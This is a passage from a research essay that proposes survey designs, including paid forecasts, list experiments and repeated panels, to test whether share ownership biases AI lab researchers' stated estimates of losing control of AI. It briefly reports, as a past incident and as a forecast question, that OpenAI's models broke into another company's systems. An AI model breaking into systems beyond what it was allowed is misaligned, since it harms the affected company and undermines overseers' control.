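A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bad news with a likelihood ratio of 2 makes the odds 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 18.2%. Good news with a likelihood ratio of ½ makes the odds 1 to 18, which is a probability of 1/19, or 5.3%.

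The bad news raises the probability by 8.2 points and the good news lowers it by only 4.7, even though they are equally strong. A survey that compared these changes directly would wrongly accuse an unbiased researcher of overreacting to bad news. A better measure uses logarithms:

response = ln(new odds ÷ old odds) ÷ ln(likelihood ratio)

This response equals 1 for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. Suppose researchers with large stakes typically move from 10% to 5.3% after good news but only to 14% after bad news. Their response is 1 to good news and 0.55 to bad news, so they discount bad news by 0.45. If colleagues with small stakes responded equally to both, motivated belief would be a good explanation.

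A weak response to unwelcome news isn't enough to show motivated belief, because lab staff may have already heard the news. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The audience chose to attend and no comparison group heard a reassuring talk, so the poll did not test motivated belief. But it suggests that familiar arguments will barely move AI researchers. If they have already heard both the welcome and the unwelcome news, they should respond weakly to both, whereas motivated belief should weaken only their response to the unwelcome news.

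*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the closest attempt with AI researchers. Field randomly assigned each of 111 AI experts one of four readings and asked how much they agreed with nine statements before and after reading it. Three readings were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

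Field takes this as a sign that experts have settled worldviews, and says they may be defensive. But the experiment was too small to show much either way, since only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. Answers to one typical statement had a standard deviation of 1.19 on a five-point scale, so the difference between two groups of 22 has a margin of error of about 0.7 points. Subtracting each person's earlier answer should narrow it. There was also no reassuring text as strong as the warnings, and the paper reports nothing about shares. AI researchers have therefore been given readings at random, but the good-and-bad-news design has yet to be tried on them.

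The hardest part would be finding news whose strength as evidence is known. A survey could invent a safety test that dangerous models fail two-thirds of the time and safe models fail one-third of the time. Failing would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the model being dangerous, and passing would have a ratio of ½. But bad news about an imaginary model doesn't threaten anyone's shares, so respondents have no reason to resist it. They might resist real test results, but researchers disagree about what those results mean. The survey could ask respondents how likely a result would be if the danger were real and how likely if it weren't, and use their answers to calculate each person's ratio. Asking before revealing the result would make it harder for them to adjust these answers to suit themselves.

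This design would also miss some strategic statements. A researcher who always reports half of her true odds would still have a response of 1, because she would halve them both before and after the news. The design also needs more people than the policy experiment. If individual responses have a standard deviation of 1, then 200 researchers, split evenly by stake and type of news, would give a margin of error of 0.55, which is too wide to detect the difference of 0.45 in the example.

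### Paying for accurate forecasts

A survey could also pay researchers for accuracy, so that understating a risk would lose them money. The usual penalty is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*.

The score rewards honesty. If a researcher believes an event has probability q and reports p, her expected penalty is:

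q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, so her best choice is to report p = q. Suppose she is paid $100 minus $100 times the penalty. If she believes 30% but reports 15%, she earns $100 × 0.15² = $2.25 less on average than if she had reported 30%.

The questions would have to be about events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as whether any frontier lab will report in 2027 that one of its models broke into another company's systems. Surveyors would pay a random half of respondents for accuracy and leave the rest unpaid. If researchers with large stakes were knowingly understating the risk, payment should bring their forecasts closer to everyone else's. If they sincerely underestimated it, their forecasts should stay too low even when they are paid, and the events should happen more often than they forecast. If their concern followed the evidence,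 the size of their stake should make little difference to their accuracy.

This makes paid forecasting the only one of the six designs that could show who is closer to the truth, but it would require forecasts of many events. If 20 independent events each have a 30% chance of happening, luck alone can put the proportion that happen about 20 percentage points above or below 30%. Comparing researchers' forecasts of the same events removes some of this luck.

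Payment also works worst on researchers with the largest financial stakes, who matter most here. A researcher with $10 million in shares won't care about $2.25, so a gap that remained after payment might only mean that she ignored the money. Others might think harder when paid and give up a comforting belief, which would look as if they had been lying before. A survey should also avoid questions that encourage employees to reveal incidents their company hasn't disclosed.

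We can't use the same method for extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the payment if it happened. A researcher could receive money only if extinction didn't happen (an outcome of 0), and her payment would then be $100 × (1 − p²). She would maximise that by reporting a probability of zero, whatever she believed.

Paying a worried researcher now and having her repay the money later if humanity survives gets around this, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how likely she thinks extinction is. At 5% interest, a fair repayment for $100 after ten years is $163 if she sees no chance of extinction, and $163 ÷ 0.95, or about $171, if she sees a 5% chance. But someone who sees no danger and wants 5.5% interest would also settle on $171. Small differences in how people value money over time would obscure differences in what they believe about AI.

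Paying AI researchers for accurate forecasts is also still a proposal.

### Comparing one's own lab with a rival

Even a very worried researcher might judge her own employer too generously. Neil Weinstein found a similar bias in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980). Students tended to think they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones.

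To look for it at the labs, a survey could ask how likely people would be to lose control if the respondent's employer were the first to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and then ask the same about a named rival. One lab really might be safer, so the survey needs answers from both. For two labs, A and B:

own-lab discount = ½ × [(B's risk − A's risk, according to A's staff) + (A's risk − B's risk, according to B's staff)]

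If everyone agrees that lab A's risk is 10% and lab B's is 20%, the discount is ½ × (10 − 10) = 0. If each lab's staff put their own lab's risk at 10% and the other's at 20%, the discount is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 points, and at least one group must be wrong.

Researchers may rate their own lab as less risky than its rivals for reasons other than money. People tend to join the lab they consider safest, and they know more about its precautions than about a rival's. If the gap in ratings comes from motivated belief, it should grow with financial stake among people who joined the same lab at about the same time. If researchers are strategically understating their lab's risk, the gap should also grow with stake, but it should shrink when they are sure that their managers can't see the answers. If their concern is driven by evidence, the gap should have no link with stake once we allow for what they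 know.

A researcher can also easily guess the purpose of this pair of questions and give both labs the same number to look fair. To prevent this, the survey could ask each person about only one lab, chosen at random, but it would then need more respondents.

In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). OpenAI averaged 1.50, DeepMind 1.37 and Facebook 0.58. Academics gave OpenAI 1.55 and industry researchers gave it 1.21, but only 19 people in industry rated it, and the difference is within the margin of error. The published results don't compare employees' trust in their own company with their trust in its rivals, so that comparison is still a proposal.

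Zhang and colleagues showed each respondent five organisations from a much longer list, so only a few people in industry rated OpenAI. A new survey would do better to ask about only three or four labs. It would also have to include Anthropic, which didn't exist when the survey ran in 2019.

### Asking about shares first or last

Any survey of financial stakes has to ask about shares, and it could put that question before the risk questions for a random half of respondents and after them for the rest. Schuman and Presser reported many such question-order experiments in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981).

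Suppose researchers with large stakes average 12% when they have just reported their shares and 16% when they haven't, while those with small stakes average 15% either way. The effect of the reminder is:

(12 − 16) − (15 − 15) = −4 points

The people with small stakes show whether a question about money changes answers for some other reason, such as by annoying respondents.

If concern follows the evidence, asking researchers about their holdings first shouldn't change how concerned they say they are. Motivated belief would explain the 4-point drop if the reminder of their holdings made them more eager for reassurance. But a reminder could also make a researcher notice her conflict of interest and correct for it, which would raise her answer. Someone answering strategically might raise hers too, because she now knows the surveyors will compare it with her holdings. So a change in either direction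 would suggest that holdings affect answers without showing how.

Finding no change would be even harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff have probably thought about their shares most days since the listing, so one more reminder may add nothing. Some of the wealthiest respondents might also quit a survey that opens by asking what they own, which would change the average in that half even if nobody's views changed.

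If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, a survey of 400 people in four equal groups would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Detecting a 4-point effect would take more than 1,500 people.

This is also a proposal for AI researchers, though question order may already affect their answers. Dreksler and colleagues asked people what makes a being deserve moral consideration only after several questions about AI with feelings, and they think the earlier questions probably influenced the answers. Randomizing the question order would have shown how much.

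### Hiding individual answers

A list experiment lets people admit something without revealing it, even to the survey team. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced it in a 1984 doctoral thesis, *A New Survey Technique for Studying Deviant Behavior*. A control group sees a list of harmless statements and says how many are true, but not which ones. A treatment group sees the same list with one sensitive statement added.

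For AI researchers, the harmless statements might be "I have worked in more than one country" and "I reviewed a paper this year". The sensitive one might be "I think there is at least a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI". If the control group averages 1.9 true statements and the treatment group 2.4, about 50% of researchers agree with the sensitive statement.

The survey would also ask some researchers the question directly. If the list experiment suggested that 50% agreed but only 30% said so openly, about 20% would be hiding their concern. Strategic statement predicts a gap like this, and the gap should be larger among people with large stakes if money is the reason. Motivated belief and evidence-driven concern both predict no gap, because in both cases people say what they believe, so a list experiment can detect dishonesty but not self-deception.

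*Hidden Topics* (2026) explains that a list experiment assumes people count truthfully and that the added statement doesn't change how they answer the others. The paper applies list experiments to AI models, where a program can repeat the question thousands of times and check the second assumption by adding a meaningless or plainly false statement. A survey of researchers could do the same check only by splitting an already small sample further. A short search found no list experiment on AI researchers.

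Hiding the answers makes the estimate very imprecise. With 400 people in two equal groups and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.196, or about 20 percentage points

The estimate of 50% could then easily come out as 30%, even if nobody hid anything. If the survey split the same 400 people by stake, the margin on the difference between those with large and small stakes would be about 39 points. Narrowing the overall margin to 5 points would take about 6,100 people, more than Anthropic employs.

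*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) offers a way to save some respondents. Everyone answers the direct question as well, and the list is used only to find hidden agreement among those who said no:

total = share who agree openly + share who don't × list estimate among those who don't

This cuts the margin from about 20 points to 14 if half of the 400 agree openly, but only to about 19 if a tenth do. The formula also assumes that nobody falsely claims to be worried, and critics suspect lab researchers of doing that.

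### What each explanation predicts

| Design | Evidence-driven concern | Motivated belief | Strategic statement | Use on AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy choices | Risk reduction matters, and the employer's advantage matters equally at every stake | The employer's advantage matters more to people with large stakes | The same, especially when legislators will see the results | Proposal; a short search found none |
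| Good or bad news | Equal response to equally strong news | Weaker response to unwelcome news as stake grows | Possibly no sign, if people shift both answers equally | In part: Field assigned readings at random |
| Paid forecasts | Stake makes little difference to accuracy | Differences by stake remain when people are paid | Differences by stake shrink when people are paid | Proposal |
| Own lab and rival | No link between stake and own-lab discount | Discount grows with stake | Discount grows with stake and shrinks in private | In part: Zhang and colleagues measured trust in named companies |
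| Shares first or last | Order doesn't matter | Order may change large stakeholders' answers in either direction | The same | Proposal |
| List experiment | Hidden and open answers agree | Hidden and open answers agree | Hidden and open answers differ | Proposal; a short search found none |

No single design separates all three explanations. The most useful pair is probably questions about policy choices, which can detect the influence of shareholding among a few hundred respondents, and questions about good or bad news, which test motivated belief most directly.

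### A sample questionnaire

A survey that used all six designs would probably lose many respondents. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues took a median of 17 minutes, and more than a fifth of Field's respondents had dropped out by the end of the reading. The questions below leave out the list experiment, which needs the most respondents.

1. Who is your employer, and what year did you join?
2. What is the probability, in per cent, that by 2050 AI systems will act against their developers' or society's wishes and people won't be able to reliably correct or stop them?
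3. What would that probability be if your employer were the first to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything? What if [a named rival] were the first? (The order of the two varies at random.)
4. How strongly would you support each of these ten policies, from 0 to 100? For example: "This law would reduce the probability in question 2 by [0, 1 or 3] percentage points. It would cost your employer [less than, the same as or more than] its main rivals."
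5. A lab is about to publish the results of a safety test. How likely is a bad result if people are going to lose control of AI? How likely is it if they aren't?
6. Here is the result. (A random half of respondents see a real result that was good, and the others see one that was bad.) Had you already heard it? What is your answer to question 2 now?
7. What is the probability that a frontier lab will report in 2027 that one of its models broke into another company's systems? (A random half can earn up to $100 for accuracy.)
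8. Roughly what fraction of your household's wealth is in shares or options in your employer, including any that haven't vested? What fraction is in other AI companies? (A random half answer this straight after question 1.)
9. If governments paused the training of the most powerful AI models for three months, would those holdings be worth more, less or about the same?

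## Could repeated surveys show whether gaining or selling shares changes researchers' views?

Repeated surveys could probably show whether selling a lot of shares changes researchers' stated concern by five percentage points or more. But a few hundred lab researchers would have to answer several times, which is a lot to ask of a small and wary group. A single survey can only compare people who own different numbers of shares, and those people may differ in many other ways.

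### Why ask the same people twice?

Ines, the hypothetical researcher who put the risk at 35% both before and after joining a lab, makes lab staff look more worried in a single survey, but a repeated survey shows no change in her estimate.

We can write anyone's answer as:

answer = personal level + effect of events + b × exposure + noise

A researcher's personal level is the part of her answers that comes from things about her that stay the same, such as her temperament, her training and why she took the job. Her exposure is the value of her shares in her employer. If we subtract her first answer from her second, the personal level cancels. So does any selection that works through it, for example if people who are less worried by temperament are more likely to take jobs that come with shares.

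Events don't cancel, because alarming news between the two surveys could make everyone more worried. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a comparison group:

effect = change among people whose holdings changed − change among comparable people whose holdings did not

Suppose concern about loss of control rises from 15% to 22% among researchers who sell their shares, and from 16% to 19% among similar colleagues who keep theirs. The estimated effect of selling is 7 − 3 = 4 percentage points. It doesn't matter that the sellers started out slightly less worried.

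The method assumes the two groups' views would have changed by the same amount if nobody had sold. We can't observe that, but two surveys before the sale would show whether their views were already diverging. The assumption fails if worry causes the sale. For example, a researcher who sees bad test results may expect a pause in development, sell before the price falls, and also report more concern. It would then look as if selling had removed her bias.

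### What changes besides the shares

Joining a lab is the hardest event to learn from because a new employee gets shares, a new salary, new colleagues and access to unpublished test results at about the same time, and may also sign a confidentiality agreement. The best comparison may be with researchers who join a government office that tests AI models, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They get some of the same information without the shares, although their colleagues are different too.

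A researcher who stays at the lab gains from a higher share price both before and after her shares vest, so vesting changes her financial exposure less than it seems to. Before the shares vest, however, she would lose them by quitting. If her answers change when they vest, her reduced dependence on her employer is a likelier reason than the share price. The company usually sets vesting dates when it grants the shares, so later news can't affect those dates.

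Anthropic's new hires wait six months before any shares vest, while OpenAI has dropped this requirement. A survey could therefore compare how views change between the fifth and seventh months at the two companies. Wilson (2026) points out in *AI liquidity* that vesting can also leave people with less cash, because they may owe tax on shares they can't yet sell.

Tender offers change exposure much more. Wilson reports that OpenAI completed at least eight share sales in five years that paid employees more than $9 billion. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of nearly $11 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million.

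Only people who had held their shares for at least two years could take part in the sale, and Fortune (2024) described a similar rule for an earlier one. Someone who had held shares for 25 months could therefore sell, while a colleague who had held them for 23 months couldn't, though the two were probably alike in most other ways. A survey could compare everyone just above the cut-off with everyone just below it, whether or not they sold, which would avoid the problem of worried people choosing to sell. But only about 600 people sold, so there might be just a few dozen people close to the cut-off.

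A public listing changes many things at once. Anthropic's staff got a share price they could check every day, and the company planned a special class of stock that gives non-founder employees votes on a few matters, according to its filing. Securities law also limits what a company can say publicly around a listing, which could make its staff more guarded without changing their beliefs.

Although OpenAI stayed private, its staff's answers don't show how the views of Anthropic's staff would have changed without a listing. *Sam Altman's OpenAI Is in Talks for a New Funding Round* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that Altman gave safety concerns as a reason for not listing. Hearing this from their chief executive may have made OpenAI's staff more worried.

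Price changes after a listing can be more useful. Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10% before trading opened on 20 November, amid fears of insider selling and falls in other AI stocks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. A fall like this costs a researcher with large holdings far more than a colleague with small ones, but gives both little new information about whether AI is dangerous.

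Anthropic's restrictions on selling shares end in stages, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists from the prospectus. Staff have two main opportunities to sell, on the first day of trading and after the company's 2026 results. The four releases between 15 December and 2 February seem to be mainly for outside investors. These dates show only who is allowed to sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that outsiders can't immediately tell how many holders sold, so a survey would have to ask respondents whether they had sold.

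After those two opportunities, most employees must agree in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. Many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. This rule is mainly meant to reduce insider trading, but it would also help a survey. Worry may have led a researcher to sell if her concern rises before she signs the agreement, but the sale is a better explanation if her concern rises only afterward, once the shares are sold. However, the policy also aims to let executives discuss sensitive information more openly, so researchers may learn more about the company just as they start selling.

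A researcher who leaves a lab loses her salary, her colleagues, her access to unpublished results and usually her unvested shares. She no longer has to worry about promotion, but she may still be afraid to speak, as many former OpenAI employees had reason to be. If her stated concern jumps after she leaves, she may have changed her mind or been hiding her views. A survey could compare leavers who kept large holdings with leavers who had sold theirs, since both groups have left their jobs.

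### Fewer shares or more security?

Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical researcher who says 15%, sells $5 million of shares. She now has less to lose if the share price falls, but she also has several million dollars in the bank. That security might make her more willing to contradict her managers or think about frightening possibilities, even if the shares never biased her.

We could separate the two effects by comparing sellers with colleagues who keep their shares but receive a similar amount of cash, for example from an inheritance or the sale of a stake in a company unrelated to AI.

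effect of lower exposure = change among sellers − change among people with a cash windfall

If concern rises by 6 points among sellers, 4 among people with a windfall and 1 among everyone else, financial security explains 3 points of the sellers' rise and lower exposure explains 2. The comparison is imperfect because people with a windfall still own their shares and so end up richer than the sellers.

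For this comparison, the survey must record the dollar value of each researcher's shares as well as S, the fraction of household wealth in the employer's shares. If Ruth had $5 million in shares and nothing else, inheriting $5 million would cut her S from 1 to 0.5, but a 10% fall in the share price would still cost her $500,000.

People who give their shares away reduce their exposure without gaining any cash. According to Mint, Anthropic's donation match is less generous for staff hired after 17 May 2024, who can pledge at most a quarter of their vested shares and get a one-to-one match. People hired a few weeks apart, on either side of that date, therefore have different incentives to donate. But the company was still small then, so few people can have joined close to the cut-off.

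### How many researchers are needed?

To compare two groups in a single survey, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the survey 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the effect is 5 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × (25 / 5)² = 392.

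Asking the same people before and after multiplies the 392 people needed in each group by 2 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between a person's two answers. If r is 0.5, each group still needs 392 people. If r is 0.8, each needs 392 × 0.4, or about 157. Averaging two answers from before and two from after halves the 157, as long as random fluctuations in one answer are unrelated to those in the next.

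| Design | Correlation between answers | Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One survey | Not needed | 5 points | 392 |
| One answer before, one after | 0.5 | 5 points | 392 |
| One answer before, one after | 0.8 | 5 points | 157 |
| Two answers before, two after | 0.8 | 5 points | 79 |
| One answer before, one after | 0.8 | 2.5 points | 628 |

We don't know how stable lab researchers' answers are over several months. At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, 61% of people gave the same answer before and after, but only about an hour had passed and they were choosing from seven broad ranges.

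There also appears to be no public count of researchers at the labs. If a third of Anthropic's 5,300 employees do research, it has about 1,770 researchers. At a 15% response rate, as in the AI Impacts survey, about 265 of them would answer the first survey. Only 89 of the 129 people who answered Kestin and Soares' first survey (69%) could be matched to the second. At that rate, about 183 Anthropic researchers would complete both surveys, fewer than the 314 needed for two groups of 157. To reach 314, the survey would need participants from several labs or a response rate of about 26%, and probably higher because people are more likely to drop out over several months than over one evening.

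### Giving researchers shares at random

Random assignment would remove most of these problems, but nobody will give randomly chosen researchers $44 million. A cheaper experiment could randomly give some researchers outside the labs small holdings in AI companies and others a broad-market fund of the same value, so that both groups received a gift and a reason to follow share prices. The fund would have to exclude the big AI companies, which make up a large part of most market indexes.

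Jha and Shayo's experiment with Israeli voters is a good model. They gave participants claims on the research budget that tracked share prices, without buying any shares. They sorted participants into 104 blocks of about 13 similar people and randomised within each block.

In Jha and Shayo's experiment, 840 of the 1,036 people assigned assets completed the instructions and agreed to continue. Jha and Shayo mostly compared everyone assigned assets with the control group, because people who agree may differ from people who refuse. If 81% of AI researchers also accepted, a 5-point effect on those who accepted would average about 4 points across everyone assigned assets. Detecting this smaller effect would require about 239 people per group instead of 157.

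An experiment could also assign the same kind of claim, but with a larger payout when AI shares fall. Jha and Shayo expected that large bets against the market would have weakened the effect they found, but they didn't assign any. AI researchers betting for and against AI companies would both have a reason to follow the news, so learning should change their views in the same direction, while motivated belief should make their views diverge. Comparing the two groups would help separate the two explanations that the Israeli experiment left open.

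Giving a $1,000 holding to each person in three groups of 239 would cost $717,000. But each holding would be worth only about 1/44,000 as much as the average Anthropic employee's promised shares, so finding no effect wouldn't rule out an effect on lab staff.

The experiment would also deliberately create conflicts of interest. The team should exclude people who evaluate AI systems or advise regulators, and let anyone cash out early. Explaining the experiment afterwards might not undo its effects, since the change in Israeli participants' political views was still visible a year later. The team couldn't fully explain the purpose in advance without influencing the answers. Separate surveys hid the purpose from the Israeli voters, but AI researchers would probably guess why someone had given them AI shares.

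Another option is to offer randomly chosen lab staff free financial advice, which might persuade some of them to sell part of their shares. This would involve large sums of real money, but it would need far too many people. If the offer led an extra 20 in 100 to sell, and selling changed their views by 5 points, the average change across the group would be only 1 point. Detecting that would take 25 times as many people as detecting a 5-point average change, or about 3,900 per group.

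### Recruiting without the employer

A lab could provide a full list of its researchers, but staff might then suspect that their managers would see the answers. A university team could instead find researchers through papers, conference programmes and personal websites, and ask them to invite colleagues. The team should write to personal email addresses because these still work after someone changes jobs.

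This approach would miss many people whose work is secret, and researchers might mostly invite friends who share their views. Recruiting people who had signed a petition would be worse, because they have already said they are worried.

A repeated survey can't be completely anonymous, because the team has to link each person's answers across rounds. Even with names removed, some people could be identified from their other details. Suppose the survey sorts 1,770 researchers by six joining years, eight specialisms and five levels of wealth. There would be about seven people on average in each of the 240 combinations, but a very rich person in a rare specialism who joined in 2021 might be the only one with that combination.

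To protect respondents' privacy, one organisation could keep their names and another their answers, with random codes linking the two. The team could publish results only for groups of at least ten people and destroy the names after the last round. It shouldn't release individual answers, even without names, so outside experts would have to check the analysis on the team's own computers.

Repeated surveys can miss an effect when people drop out. Suppose 200 sellers answer the first survey and 140 answer the last. If those 140 haven't changed their minds and the missing 60 have become 10 points more worried, the true average increase is 3 points, but the survey would show none. The team could check whether the dropouts' first answers were unusual, then send a random sample of them a one-minute version of the survey. A $50 payment may do little to persuade millionaires to answer. Jha and Shayo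 learned the vote choices of about 97% of their participants, partly because the survey company also collected this information itself.

### Incidents between surveys

In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI completed a share sale of about $7 billion (李, *IPO前再套现*). Surveys in June and September would have captured the effects of both events. If concern had risen by 8 points at OpenAI and 3 at Anthropic, a difference-in-differences analysis would subtract Anthropic's rise from OpenAI's and attribute the remaining 5 points to the share sale, even if the break-in caused all of them. It would be safer to compare OpenAI staff who could sell shares with colleagues who couldn't, because both groups worked at the company during the break-in.

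Much smaller events can also affect answers. The average estimate among Kestin and Soares' respondents rose by 6 points on the evening of a public talk, more than the effect the survey would be meant to detect. Lab researchers would probably react less to such a talk.

The team should publicly register its analysis plan before the first round. With six kinds of event, five questions and three ways to measure holdings, the team could run 90 tests, and four or five would probably look significant by chance. In the plan, the team should specify the main question, the groups and the smallest effect that matters. It should also specify what it will do if a major incident happens between rounds, such as adding a short survey within a week.

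### The study I would run

The most promising study would follow Anthropic researchers through 2027, because the company's trading rules make them schedule most sales in advance. The last general restrictions on staff other than the founders end by 17 May at the latest. The study would compare three groups with similar holdings and joining dates:

- researchers who have arranged to sell at least half of their shares between June and August
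- researchers who have arranged to sell at least half, but not before December
- researchers who receive a large amount of cash from elsewhere between June and August and keep their shares.

The second group is a better comparison than people who never plan to sell, because its members have also decided to reduce their holdings. All three groups would answer in March, May, September and November. A fifth round in early 2028 would show whether the later sellers' views changed in the same way after their own sales.

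The main measure would be respondents' estimate of the probability of losing control of AI by 2050. They would also rate their own lab and a rival. With 79 people in each of the first two groups, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Few researchers will receive a large windfall, so the third group might have only 30 people. The study could then reliably detect only a difference of about 7 points or more between that group and sellers.

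If selling made no difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3.5 to 3.5 points, which would rule out a 5-point effect. That would be good evidence that researchers weren't adjusting their answers to protect their shares. It would be weaker evidence against motivated belief, because researchers could keep beliefs they formed while they owned the shares.

| Result | Best explanation |
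|---|---|
| Sellers' concern rises by at least 5 points more than later sellers' after the sale, and clearly more than among people with a windfall | Bias: owning the shares had lowered stated concern |
| Sellers' concern falls by at least 5 points relative to both other groups after the sale | Bias: owning the shares had raised stated concern |
| Concern rises equally among sellers and people with a windfall | Financial security matters more than the shares |
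| Sellers' concern rises before they arrange the sale, and not afterwards | Worry led them to sell, which is evidence against bias |
| Sellers and later sellers change by nearly the same amount, and the confidence interval excludes 5 points | Evidence against a large bias that ends when people sell |
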